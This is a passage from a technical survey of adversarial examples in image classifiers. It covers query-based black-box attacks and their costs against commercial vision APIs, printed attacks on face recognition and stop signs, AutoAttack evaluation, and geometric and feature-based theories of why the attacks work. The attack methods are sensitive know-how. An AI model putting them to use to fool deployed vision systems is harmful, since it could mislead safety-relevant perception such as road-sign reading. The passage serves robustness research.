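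Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, nudge all the pixels at once in random directions. For n random directions uᵢ the estimate is

g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) Σ uᵢ · (P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)),

where P is the probability of the target class and σ is the size of the nudge. Each pair of queries shows how strongly the probability rises along one random direction, and the weighted sum points roughly uphill. The estimate is noisy, but PGD needs only the signs, and not all of them have to be right.

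When a system returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that already has the wanted label, such as a real photograph of the target class, and move it towards the original until it reaches the decision boundary, where the label would change. The attacker then moves along the boundary to points closer to the original. In the boundary attack of Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2018), these moves are random, and the attacker keeps those that preserve the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues instead choose the direction by adding random noise to the current image many times and measuring the share of noisy copies that keep the target label. They use this share in place of the missing probability and estimate its gradient as before.

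The table gives their results for targeted attacks on Inception v3 with an L-infinity limit of 0.05. The last column shows the cost based on a price they quote for a commercial image classifier, at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 | $22 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $113 |
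| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,500 |

Hiding the probabilities therefore made the attack more than 200 times as expensive without preventing it. Ilyas and colleagues also carried out a targeted attack on Google's Cloud Vision service, which returned a short list of labels with scores that were not probabilities. The prices and methods here date from 2018, and later label-only attacks need far fewer queries. An attacker may also face limits that money can't remove, such as a cap on the query rate.

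### From pixels to printed objects

The attacks described so far give the model a digital file directly. An attack through a camera must still work after printing and under different lighting, distances and angles. The best-known demonstrations of such attacks date from 2016 to 2018 and concern the image classifiers of that time, so their success rates do not apply to current systems.

In 2016 Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed altered images and photographed them with a phone, without carefully controlling the light or the angle. When each pixel could change by at most 16 brightness levels, about two-thirds of the fast gradient sign images still received a wrong label. Images made in many small steps were less likely to stay misclassified, probably because the camera destroyed their finer adjustments.

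Sharif and colleagues, also in 2016, printed patterned eyeglass frames to fool face-recognition networks whose parameters they knew. Under controlled indoor lighting, a network misidentified one male wearer as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of images, while another impersonation succeeded in only about 16%. The frames were plainly visible because the attack limited where changes could be made rather than how large they could be.

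In a road-sign study that followed the same principle, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A classifier labeled it a 45 speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The researchers had trained the classifier themselves and gave it cropped pictures of the sign. A complete driving system would also have to find the sign and could compare many frames, so the result does not show that a car would have failed to stop.

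To make such objects, attackers optimise the average loss over many simulated conditions:

maximise the average of loss(T(x + d), y) over random transformations T,

where each T might rotate, shrink or darken the picture. Athalye and colleagues called this expectation over transformation. It sacrifices some strength under ideal conditions for a perturbation that works under most of them.

### AutoAttack

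With so many attacks available, the measured robustness of a model depends heavily on who attacks it and how well they tune the attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore proposed a fixed combination called AutoAttack, with settings that nobody adjusts for a particular model. It has four components:

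- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls, restarting from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search with a different loss and tries nine wrong classes in turn.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses a boundary, again for nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

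The loss in the second component addresses a weakness that remains in the Carlini-Wagner margin. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 1,000 leaves every label unchanged but makes the margin 1,000 times larger, which can upset the search. In its untargeted form, the DLR loss divides that margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are those two scores. The factor of 1,000 then cancels.

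AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE but 0% under targeted APGD-DLR, so a tester who ran only APGD-CE would have thought it almost immune. On another model, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. All four attacks together cut it to 18.50% because they succeeded on partly different images.

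Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. The models' ranking also changed. One CIFAR-10 model had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, compared with 47.04% for the model of Mądry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, the first model's accuracy fell to 26.93%, while the second's fell only to 44.04%. The weaker model had looked much stronger because different teams had attacked the two models in different ways.

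Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimum test. A model can withstand AutoAttack and still be fooled by an attack designed for that model. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that covered more than 120 defended models by 2022, therefore lists each model's best known robust accuracy next to its AutoAttack result, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

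## Explanations from geometry

A photograph with 150,528 pixel values is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, where distances and volumes behave very differently from those in three dimensions. Several explanations of adversarial examples start from this fact but propose different causes: the model's linearity, the angle of its decision boundary, its few remaining errors, and the huge range of inputs it assigns to a single class, such as "cat".

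### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues begin with a linear score, s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. The fast gradient sign method moves every input by ε in the harmful direction, which shifts this score by

ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight. The limit ε stays the same however many pixels there are, while the shift grows in proportion to n.

With random signs, most of the contributions cancel. The shift averages zero, and its typical size is ε√(w₁² + … + wₙ²), which equals εm√n if all the weights are equally large. The attacker's perturbation then moves the score √n times as far as random noise of the same size. This ratio is 28 for a digit with 784 pixels and 388 for a photograph with 150,528 values. Unequal weights make it somewhat smaller.

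Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that engineers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. If so, a single step along the gradient should often fool a network, and it does. Training on random noise should also hardly help. A network trained on digits with random noise of ±0.25 per pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the digits altered by the fast gradient sign method, compared with 89.4% for a network without this training. When the researchers gradually increased ε for one digit, the class scores changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong answers filled long, unbroken ranges of ε, which does not fit the scattered pockets that Szegedy and colleagues imagined.

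Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a shallow RBF network, which responds strongly only to inputs near a stored pattern and so is far from linear. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, though its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. But such networks generalise poorly, and attempts to train deeper versions failed.

Linearity cannot fully explain adversarial examples in deep networks. In targeted attacks on Inception v3, taking repeated steps and recomputing the gradient at each one worked far better than taking a single signed step. Recomputing the gradient would have helped little if the network had been close to linear over the distance of the attack.

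### A tilted boundary

A more basic objection is that the score also grows with n. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that if every added pixel contributes evidence at the same rate, the attacker has to move the score further, and the ε needed stays the same. To test this, they enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of inputs by 51. Linear support vector machines had an error of 2.7% at both sizes, and fooling them on 99% of the digits took a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. This shows that a larger n need not make a model easier to fool, but the test is weaker evidence about data whose extra inputs are independent, because enlarging a picture adds very little information.

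Linear models are not always vulnerable. In another of Tanay and Griffin's experiments, the left half of each 100 × 100 image was random noise, and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and gave the pixels on the right roughly equal weights. The smallest change that takes an image to the decision boundary turns its right half grey. A person would be undecided about that image too, so the model has no adversarial examples despite its 10,000 inputs.

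Tanay and Griffin explain adversarial examples by arguing that real data occupy only a thin part of the input space. A model's accuracy depends on where its decision boundary crosses that part, and very little on how the boundary slopes in directions where the data barely vary.

Suppose an input consists of two numbers. The first, x₁, is +1 or −1 and determines the class. The second, x₂, is irrelevant to the class and varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.001. A model that uses x₁ alone as its score is always right, and an attacker must change x₁ by 1 to reach the decision boundary. A model that uses x₁ + 100x₂ is practically as accurate, because x₂ would have to be ten standard deviations from zero to cause an error, but an attacker can reach its boundary by changing x₂ by only about 0.01.

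Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt as the angle between the model's weights and the line joining the averages of the two classes. They calculate that tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the model's answers for bell-shaped data whose variance is a million times smaller in one direction than in another.

Overfitting might produce such a tilt, since small accidental variations can help a model fit its last few difficult training examples. On the 3s and 7s, the angle was about 4° with the strongest regularisation (a penalty that discourages large weights) and about 83° with the weakest. With weak regularisation, the perturbations were small and looked like random noise, as they do for GoogLeNet. Test error was lowest at intermediate strengths. However, a strongly tilted model can also be accurate. After whitening, a rescaling that gives every direction the same variance,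 the classifier had a test error of 1.5%, but a change of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it.

Tanay and Griffin's account remains a hypothesis for deep networks. *The Dimpled Manifold Model* notes that their mathematics covers only the linear case. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) gives a more general version, in which the data lie on a low-dimensional surface, many directions lead off that surface, and a model can classify points on it well but points just beside it badly. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training on adversarial examples removes the tilt. These accounts locate adversarial examples mainly in directions the training data do not cover, but such examples can also lie among the data.

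### Two spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a dataset in which the true label is always known. Each input is a random point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The model has to tell which sphere the point is on, so an attacker who keeps the point on its original sphere cannot change the correct answer.

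They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, none of them repeated, and it made no errors on 20 million new points. But an attack that moved only along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from randomly chosen points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Overfitting is unlikely to explain these errors, since the network never saw the same training point twice. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

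The explanation lies in how a sphere's surface is distributed. In many dimensions, nearly all of it lies close to any equator you choose. Each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.045 for n = 500. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of the sphere. Its errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single cap around one pole. To cover 1% of the surface, this cap must reach down to a height of 2.33/√500, or about 0.10, so a typical point near the equator is only about 0.10 away from it. More generally, the greatest possible average distance is approximately

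d = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where μ is the share of the sphere on which the model errs and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Doubling the distance from 0.10 would require cutting the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and the measured distances were all close to this limit.

So on the spheres, even a very small error rate implies that errors are nearby. But the geometry doesn't make errors unavoidable. With unlimited training data, a simpler network that squares its hidden values learned to separate the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples. When trained on only a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random points but still had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also constructs a robust classifier for the spheres, using the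 distances between data points.

Real data are less evenly spread. Handwritten digits vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, so errors can lie far from most digits. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1% of MNIST digits but was 6.59 away from a digit on average. An ordinary network they trained had an error rate of 0.7%, but the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3. The error rate and the shape of the data cannot by themselves explain why the network's errors were so close.

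### Errors under noise

The error rate on clean photographs may be the wrong one to use. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, instead looked at how often a network misclassifies noisy copies of an image. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in each pixel value, and the network gets a share μ of the copies wrong. If the decision boundary is flat, the nearest error is at distance

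d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

For example, if the error rate is 1% at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a noisy copy is typically 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far.

Deep networks do not have flat boundaries, but most of the distances Ford and colleagues measured for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were close to this prediction. In one case, a network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error much closer, at 0.024, so a prediction for one wrong class can greatly overstate the distance to the nearest error.

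These results make adversarial examples less mysterious, since they are roughly as far from the clean image as we would expect from the network's errors under noise. Ford and colleagues also give a limit on the distance from a typical noisy copy of the image to the nearest error. This limit holds for a boundary of any shape, but it does not apply to the distance from the clean image. Neither result explains why networks make errors on noisy images that people can still recognise.

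### Are they inevitable?

Some theorems claim that no classifier could escape. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treat images as points in the cube [0, 1]ⁿ and consider a class whose label the model gives to at most half of the cube. They prove that a random image from this class is either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of an input with another label, with a probability of at least

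1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class, compared with an even spread over the whole cube. If two classes divide the cube evenly between them, U is 2, and ε = 1 is enough to catch 99.9% of images. That is a short distance in the cube of CIFAR-10 images, which measures 55 from corner to corner.

But the theorem is only useful if U is small, and photographs of one class fill a tiny part of the cube, which makes U large. Even if every image in a class only had to keep each of its 3,072 values within one half of the available range, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷². The theorem would then guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18, which is close to the typical distance of 22.6 between two random points in the cube. Shafahi and colleagues state that the class must not be too concentrated and that their bound is weak for L-infinity limits. They conclude that the distribution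 of the data, more than the number of dimensions, determines how vulnerable a classifier is.

Their definition also counts any change of label as adversarial, even a correct one. When two classes share the whole cube, most points lie close to the true border, so even a perfect classifier would have adversarial examples almost everywhere under this definition.

According to *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), Fawzi et al. and Mahloujifar et al. proved similar results for evenly spread points on spheres, balls and cubes. The paper's proof is for convolutional networks with random weights. None of these results settles what happens when a trained network classifies photographs.

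The practical importance of the theorems depends on how concentrated real images are, meaning how close most of them must lie to any error region of a given probability. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated this from samples and found that the theoretical limit on robustness was usually far above what the best models achieved. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) found an even larger gap. On CIFAR-10, with L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255, concentration alone would still allow a robust accuracy above 93.7%, and the paper concludes that concentration "is not an important factor" on such benchmarks. No one knows whether training could find a classifier that good, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that a realistic limit must also take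 the labels into account. But current evidence gives little reason to think that existing networks are weak because of an unavoidable geometric limit.

### Perceptual manifolds

A newer account looks at the inputs a network accepts instead of the shape of the data. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all inputs that it confidently assigns to that class:

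PM = {x ∈ [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9},

where D is the number of input values and p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to class c. To sample this set, they start with an image of random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes 0.9. They do this many times and compute the participation ratio of the resulting images,

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where the λs are the variances of the images along their principal directions. The ratio tells us roughly how many directions account for the variation. Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 2, and a single non-zero variance gives 1.

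For an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. A second method, which estimates dimension from the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the natural images. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, showed the same pattern. Its ratio exceeded 135,000 out of 150,528 for real descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and was about as high for a string of random letters.

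The network confidently recognises cats in an enormous number of images that look like static to a person. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap between the network and human perception exponential misalignment, because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that the set of images the network recognises as cats is so large that it passes close to every image, including every picture of a dog, so an attacker needs only a small change to move any picture into it.

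To show how dimension affects distance, they model the manifold as an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in the cube. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of these, the point and the ellipsoid's centre are two independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and the average squared difference between them is 1/6. The second term measures how far the point lies beyond the ellipsoid's surface in the remaining directions. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, with radii chosen to match the estimated volume of the undefended network's manifold, Salvatore and colleagues report that the squared distance falls from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional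 ones.

That is a large drop, but not enough to explain adversarial examples, because a perturbation within the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 has a squared length of at most 3. The distance depends on the radii as well as the dimension. A ball of radius 1 has all 3,072 dimensions, but the formula gives it a squared distance of 468, not much less than the 512 for a single point.

Salvatore and colleagues then examined 18 CIFAR-10 networks that varied widely in robustness. Networks with higher robust accuracy generally had lower-dimensional manifolds that were farther from random starting points. The squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds and close to zero for the highest-dimensional ones. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trends. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had a participation ratio of about 250, far above the 10 for natural images.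 In one network with a robust accuracy of 71%, a few classes had ratios between 80 and 140, and some of their samples looked like recognisable horses, dogs or deer.

The correlation is weak evidence that high dimension causes the vulnerability, partly because of how the researchers drew their samples. Random noise needs only a tiny change before an undefended network classifies it as a cat, so that network's samples are still almost pure noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, nearly the same as the 3,060 measured for the undefended network. A robust network requires larger changes, which make the samples less like noise and lower the ratio. So to some extent, the participation ratio and robust accuracy both measure how easily small changes to an image change the network's output. Salvatore and colleagues found that distances from natural images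 closely track those from noise, but this supports their measure of distance more than their measure of dimension.

The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figures of 10 and 20 describe the photographs in a dataset, which are only a small part of the set of images that people see as cats. That full set also extends in all 3,072 directions, since a person who recognises a cat in a photograph will still recognise it after a slight change to any pixel.

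Robustness also doesn't always require a low dimension. One network had a robust accuracy of 43%, but its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. Training on adversarial examples, the usual way to make networks robust, could also lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy without the lower dimension causing the higher accuracy. A better test would be to reduce the dimension directly, without showing the network any adversarial examples, and see whether robust accuracy rises. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that other training methods could reduce the dimension, but they studied only existing networks.

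## Explanations from what networks learn

Geometric accounts describe how close misclassified images are to ordinary ones, but they largely do not explain why a network's answer depends on patterns that people cannot see. These patterns may be good evidence about the label, or the network may pack many features into few dimensions, so that each feature interferes with the others.

### Useful features that break easily

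Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as how furry an image looks. They scale it to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation the threat model permits:

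E[min y · f(x + d)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0,

where the minimum is over all permitted d. A feature that passes the first test but has a negative value in the second is a useful, non-robust feature. It helps on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

Suppose every bright picture in the four-pixel example is (0.75, 0.65, 0.75, 0.65) and every dark one is (0.25, 0.35, 0.25, 0.35). The total brightness is 2.8 or 1.2, and the stripe score is 0.2 or −0.2. After scaling, both features have a usefulness of 1, the highest possible. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.06 can shift either value by 0.24. The robust usefulness of brightness is therefore 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7, and that of the stripes is 1 − 0.24/0.2 = −0.2. The stripes are a non-robust feature, but ordinary training doesn't favor brightness over them, because both features predict the training labels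 perfectly.

A non-robust feature can even predict the class better than a robust one. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two normally distributed classes, for which the most accurate linear score weights each direction by the class average divided by the variance. Suppose an input has two numbers, x₁, which averages ±1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and x₂, which averages ±0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best score is x₁ + 200x₂, which is right 98.7% of the time. A typical positive input scores 5, and lowering x₂ by only 0.025 reduces the score to zero. A model that used x₁ alone would be much harder to fool but only 84% accurate. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary looks similar, except that their extra direction contained no information about the class.

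### Training on images with the wrong labels

To find out whether real perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment:

1. Train an ordinary network on a standard set of images.
2. For each training image, pick a target class t.
3. Use projected gradient descent to find a small perturbation that makes the network classify the image as t.
4. Save the altered image with the label t. To a person it looks like the original image with the wrong label.
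5. Train a new network from scratch on these images only, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

On CIFAR-10 the perturbations had an L2 length of at most 0.5, less than a third of the length allowed by the usual limit of 8/255 per value. One version of the experiment used a random target class, and the other always used the next class on the list, so that every altered bird was labeled "cat" and every altered deer "dog". The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet is a selection of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes.

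| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to judge, because 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs. If the test set kept these proportions, always answering "dog" would score 58%.

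The next-class version is more informative because a network that had learned from the visible animals would call an ordinary bird a cat and score close to zero. The new network gave the correct label for 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images and the next class for only 16.2%. It was also correct on 44% of CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set. When the researchers made the altered images with an adversarially trained network, a network trained on them gave the correct label for only 5.8% of test images and the next class for 65.5%, so it had learned mainly from what people can see.

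Perturbations made in the standard way therefore contain patterns that help classify unaltered images the network has never seen. These patterns cannot all be accidents of the training set, since an accident would not help on new images. They are also strong enough to outweigh visible features that consistently indicate the wrong class. The experiment doesn't show whether every adversarial example works this way, or how much an ordinary network relies on such patterns when the visible evidence agrees with them.

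Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. To replace each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network gave nearly the same output for it as for the training image. A new network trained on the adjusted images in the ordinary way had a clean accuracy of 85.4% and a robust accuracy of 48.2% at an L2 limit of 0.25. At the same limit, robust accuracy was 4.5% for a network trained the same way on the original images and 82.5% for the adversarially trained network, so editing the data recovered only part of the robustness that adversarial training gave.

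### Objections to the experiment

The visible features may have helped in the random-target version. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature is initially uncorrelated with the label, but every attack towards "cat" raises it slightly, and a network can learn from this small but consistent shift. Goh (*Robust Feature Leakage*, 2019) attributes at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy to this effect. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (*Discussion and Author Responses*, 2019) accept the point but note that it does not affect the next-class version, in which the robust features still indicate the original class.

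Eric Wallace suggested that the second network was copying the first, since networks can also learn from other kinds of wrongly labelled data. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the result holds even when the two networks have different designs, so the second cannot be copying the first one's parameters. If it copies features instead, those features must be useful, because the second network also works on ordinary images. This seems right, so their conclusion stands.

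A stronger challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who made adversarial examples that contain no useful features. He trained a target network f and ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, on the same task, and searched for a permitted d that minimises

loss(f; x + d, t) + average of loss(fᵢ; x + d, y).

The first term pushes f towards the wrong class t, while the second keeps the other ten networks on the correct class y. Any pattern that all the networks treat as evidence for t would raise the second term, so the search has to use patterns peculiar to f. With an L2 limit of 2.5, the search succeeded for 99.3% of images, and the resulting images almost never fooled newly trained networks.

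Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment. When the network was trained on images with ordinary perturbations, its accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 33.2%. With his own perturbations, accuracy was 2.8% and the network chose the next class for 70.8% of the images, so it had learned from the visible objects. The size of the original effect also depends on the set-up. With an L-infinity limit of 8/255, even ordinary perturbations gave an accuracy of only 23.7%, and the network chose the next class more often than the correct one, for 40.4% of images.

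Adversarial examples can also arise when the data have no fragile patterns. In another of Nakkiran's tests, every image was black (−1) or white (+1) with slight noise in each pixel, and 10% of the images had the wrong label. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But after a network had fitted 10,000 training images almost perfectly, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 fooled it on nearly every test image. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

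Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing overfitting and other faults from networks would not remove the problem. Both sides can be right, since Nakkiran concludes that standard search methods find examples that come from features, while other methods can find many that come from bugs.

He also objects that the formal definition is empty, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that matches it on the data. In the earlier example of a tilted boundary, x₁ + 100x₂ counts as a useful, non-robust feature, although x₂ is noise and only x₁ predicts the class. Goh makes a similar point in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). Engstrom and colleagues concede that their formulas allow such mixtures but argue that their experiment rules them out. An attack on this model would change only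 x₂, so a network trained on the relabelled inputs could learn either that x₂ matters or that x₁ means the opposite of what it does, and neither would give good accuracy on ordinary data. The experimental evidence is therefore stronger than the definition.

### Do the features help elsewhere?

The experiments described so far all train networks to predict labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a genuine feature should also help under other kinds of training. Using features extracted from label-trained networks, they built sets of images containing only robust or only non-robust features. They then used these sets to train networks with three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to recognise altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion to remove added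 noise. The researchers fitted a simple linear classifier to what each network had learned and expressed its accuracy as a share of the accuracy with the original images.

On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, networks trained on the non-robust images kept 64.5% of the original accuracy when they learned from labels but only 14.1% when they learned through diffusion. Networks trained on the robust images kept 88.0% and 86.1%. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with contrastive learning kept 43.3% with non-robust images and 79.1% with robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training, much like a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to every training image of one class.

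This narrows the claim about non-robust features more than it refutes it. Ilyas and colleagues wrote about training on labels, which is how people train most classifiers, and a shortcut that works on new images is still useful for that purpose. The non-robust images may also be poor training material for reasons unrelated to their features. Li and colleagues show examples built from random noise that still look like noise to a person, so a method that learns by reconstructing pictures may learn little from them. When Ilyas and colleagues built non-robust CIFAR-10 images from noise, even training on labels gave only 45.6% accuracy, compared with 87.7% when they started from real images.

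Li and colleagues also report that networks trained on the "robust" images have little robustness under AutoAttack. They used an L-infinity limit where the original test used L2, which may explain part of the difference in results. But if the finding holds generally, removing fragile patterns from the data is not enough to make a network robust, and some of the cause must lie in the network itself.

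### More features than dimensions

Superposition is one such cause. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often describe a layer's output h as a sum of features, each with its own direction:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ,

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i in the input and vᵢ is a direction of length 1. A layer with n units has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. It can store many more features if it lets them overlap, and this costs little as long as most features are absent from most inputs. The cost appears when the network reads off a single feature j:

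vⱼ · h = aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ) over all other features i.

The second part is interference, a false signal from the other features.

Suppose a network represents 100 features with 20 units. However it arranges them, their typical overlap is at least √((100 − 20)/(20 × 99)) = 0.20. Suppose also that feature T overlaps by 0.2, positively or negatively, with each of the other 99, and that the network ignores any reading of T below 0.5. An ordinary input without T might contain three of the other features at full strength, two with positive overlaps and one with a negative overlap. Their overlaps add up to a false reading of 0.2, so the network correctly treats T as absent.

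Now suppose an attacker shifts each of the 99 features by 0.03, up where the overlap is positive and down where it is negative. Each shift changes the reading of T by only 0.006, but together they add 99 × 0.006 = 0.59. This raises the reading from 0.2 to 0.79, so the network detects a feature that the input does not contain. Random shifts of the same size would largely cancel, with a typical effect of 0.06. In a layer with 100 units, the overlaps could all be zero, and the attack would not change the reading of T.

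This is the same arithmetic that Goodfellow and colleagues applied to pixels, but superposition also explains why unrelated features affect the score at all. The advantage depends on how we limit the attacker. The 99 shifts have a combined L2 length of 0.30, so under an L2 limit the attack is only about twice as effective as changing T directly.

### Toy models and ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Elhage and colleagues had introduced such networks in 2022 and suggested the link to adversarial examples. These networks use more superposition when features are rarer, so Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of them, varying how often each feature appeared from 10% to 100% of the time. They measured how much a perturbation 10% as long as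 the average input could worsen the reconstruction.

Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Changing how rare the features are also changes the test data, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should, if anything, hide the trend. They then ran the experiment in reverse by training new networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. These networks were more robust and stored fewer features per unit. In the pair of networks they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about half as large in the robust one. The robust networks were often more robust than their superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

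The evidence from real image networks is less direct, because nobody knows all of their features. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of active features. They applied these to several copies of ResNet18, some ordinary and some adversarially trained. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the robust networks' outputs more accurately, as we would expect if those networks used less superposition. Attacks with many small steps also raised the average number of active features in the final stage from 126 to 351, while a single signed step left it almost unchanged at 128.

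Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason for the better reconstruction, but non-robust features could also explain it. If adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, fewer remain to reconstruct, whether or not the dropped ones overlapped. Gorton and Lewis also stress that there is no method yet for varying superposition directly in a real model, so they cannot say how much of the model's vulnerability superposition causes.

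### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied classifiers instead of reconstruction. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. The researchers can therefore recompute the true label after any perturbation. The network squeezes the input through a layer with fewer units than there are classes. Because it is linear, the L2 perturbation that best moves an input from class j to class k has an exact form:

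d ∝ Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ),

where W maps the input to the narrow layer and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes.

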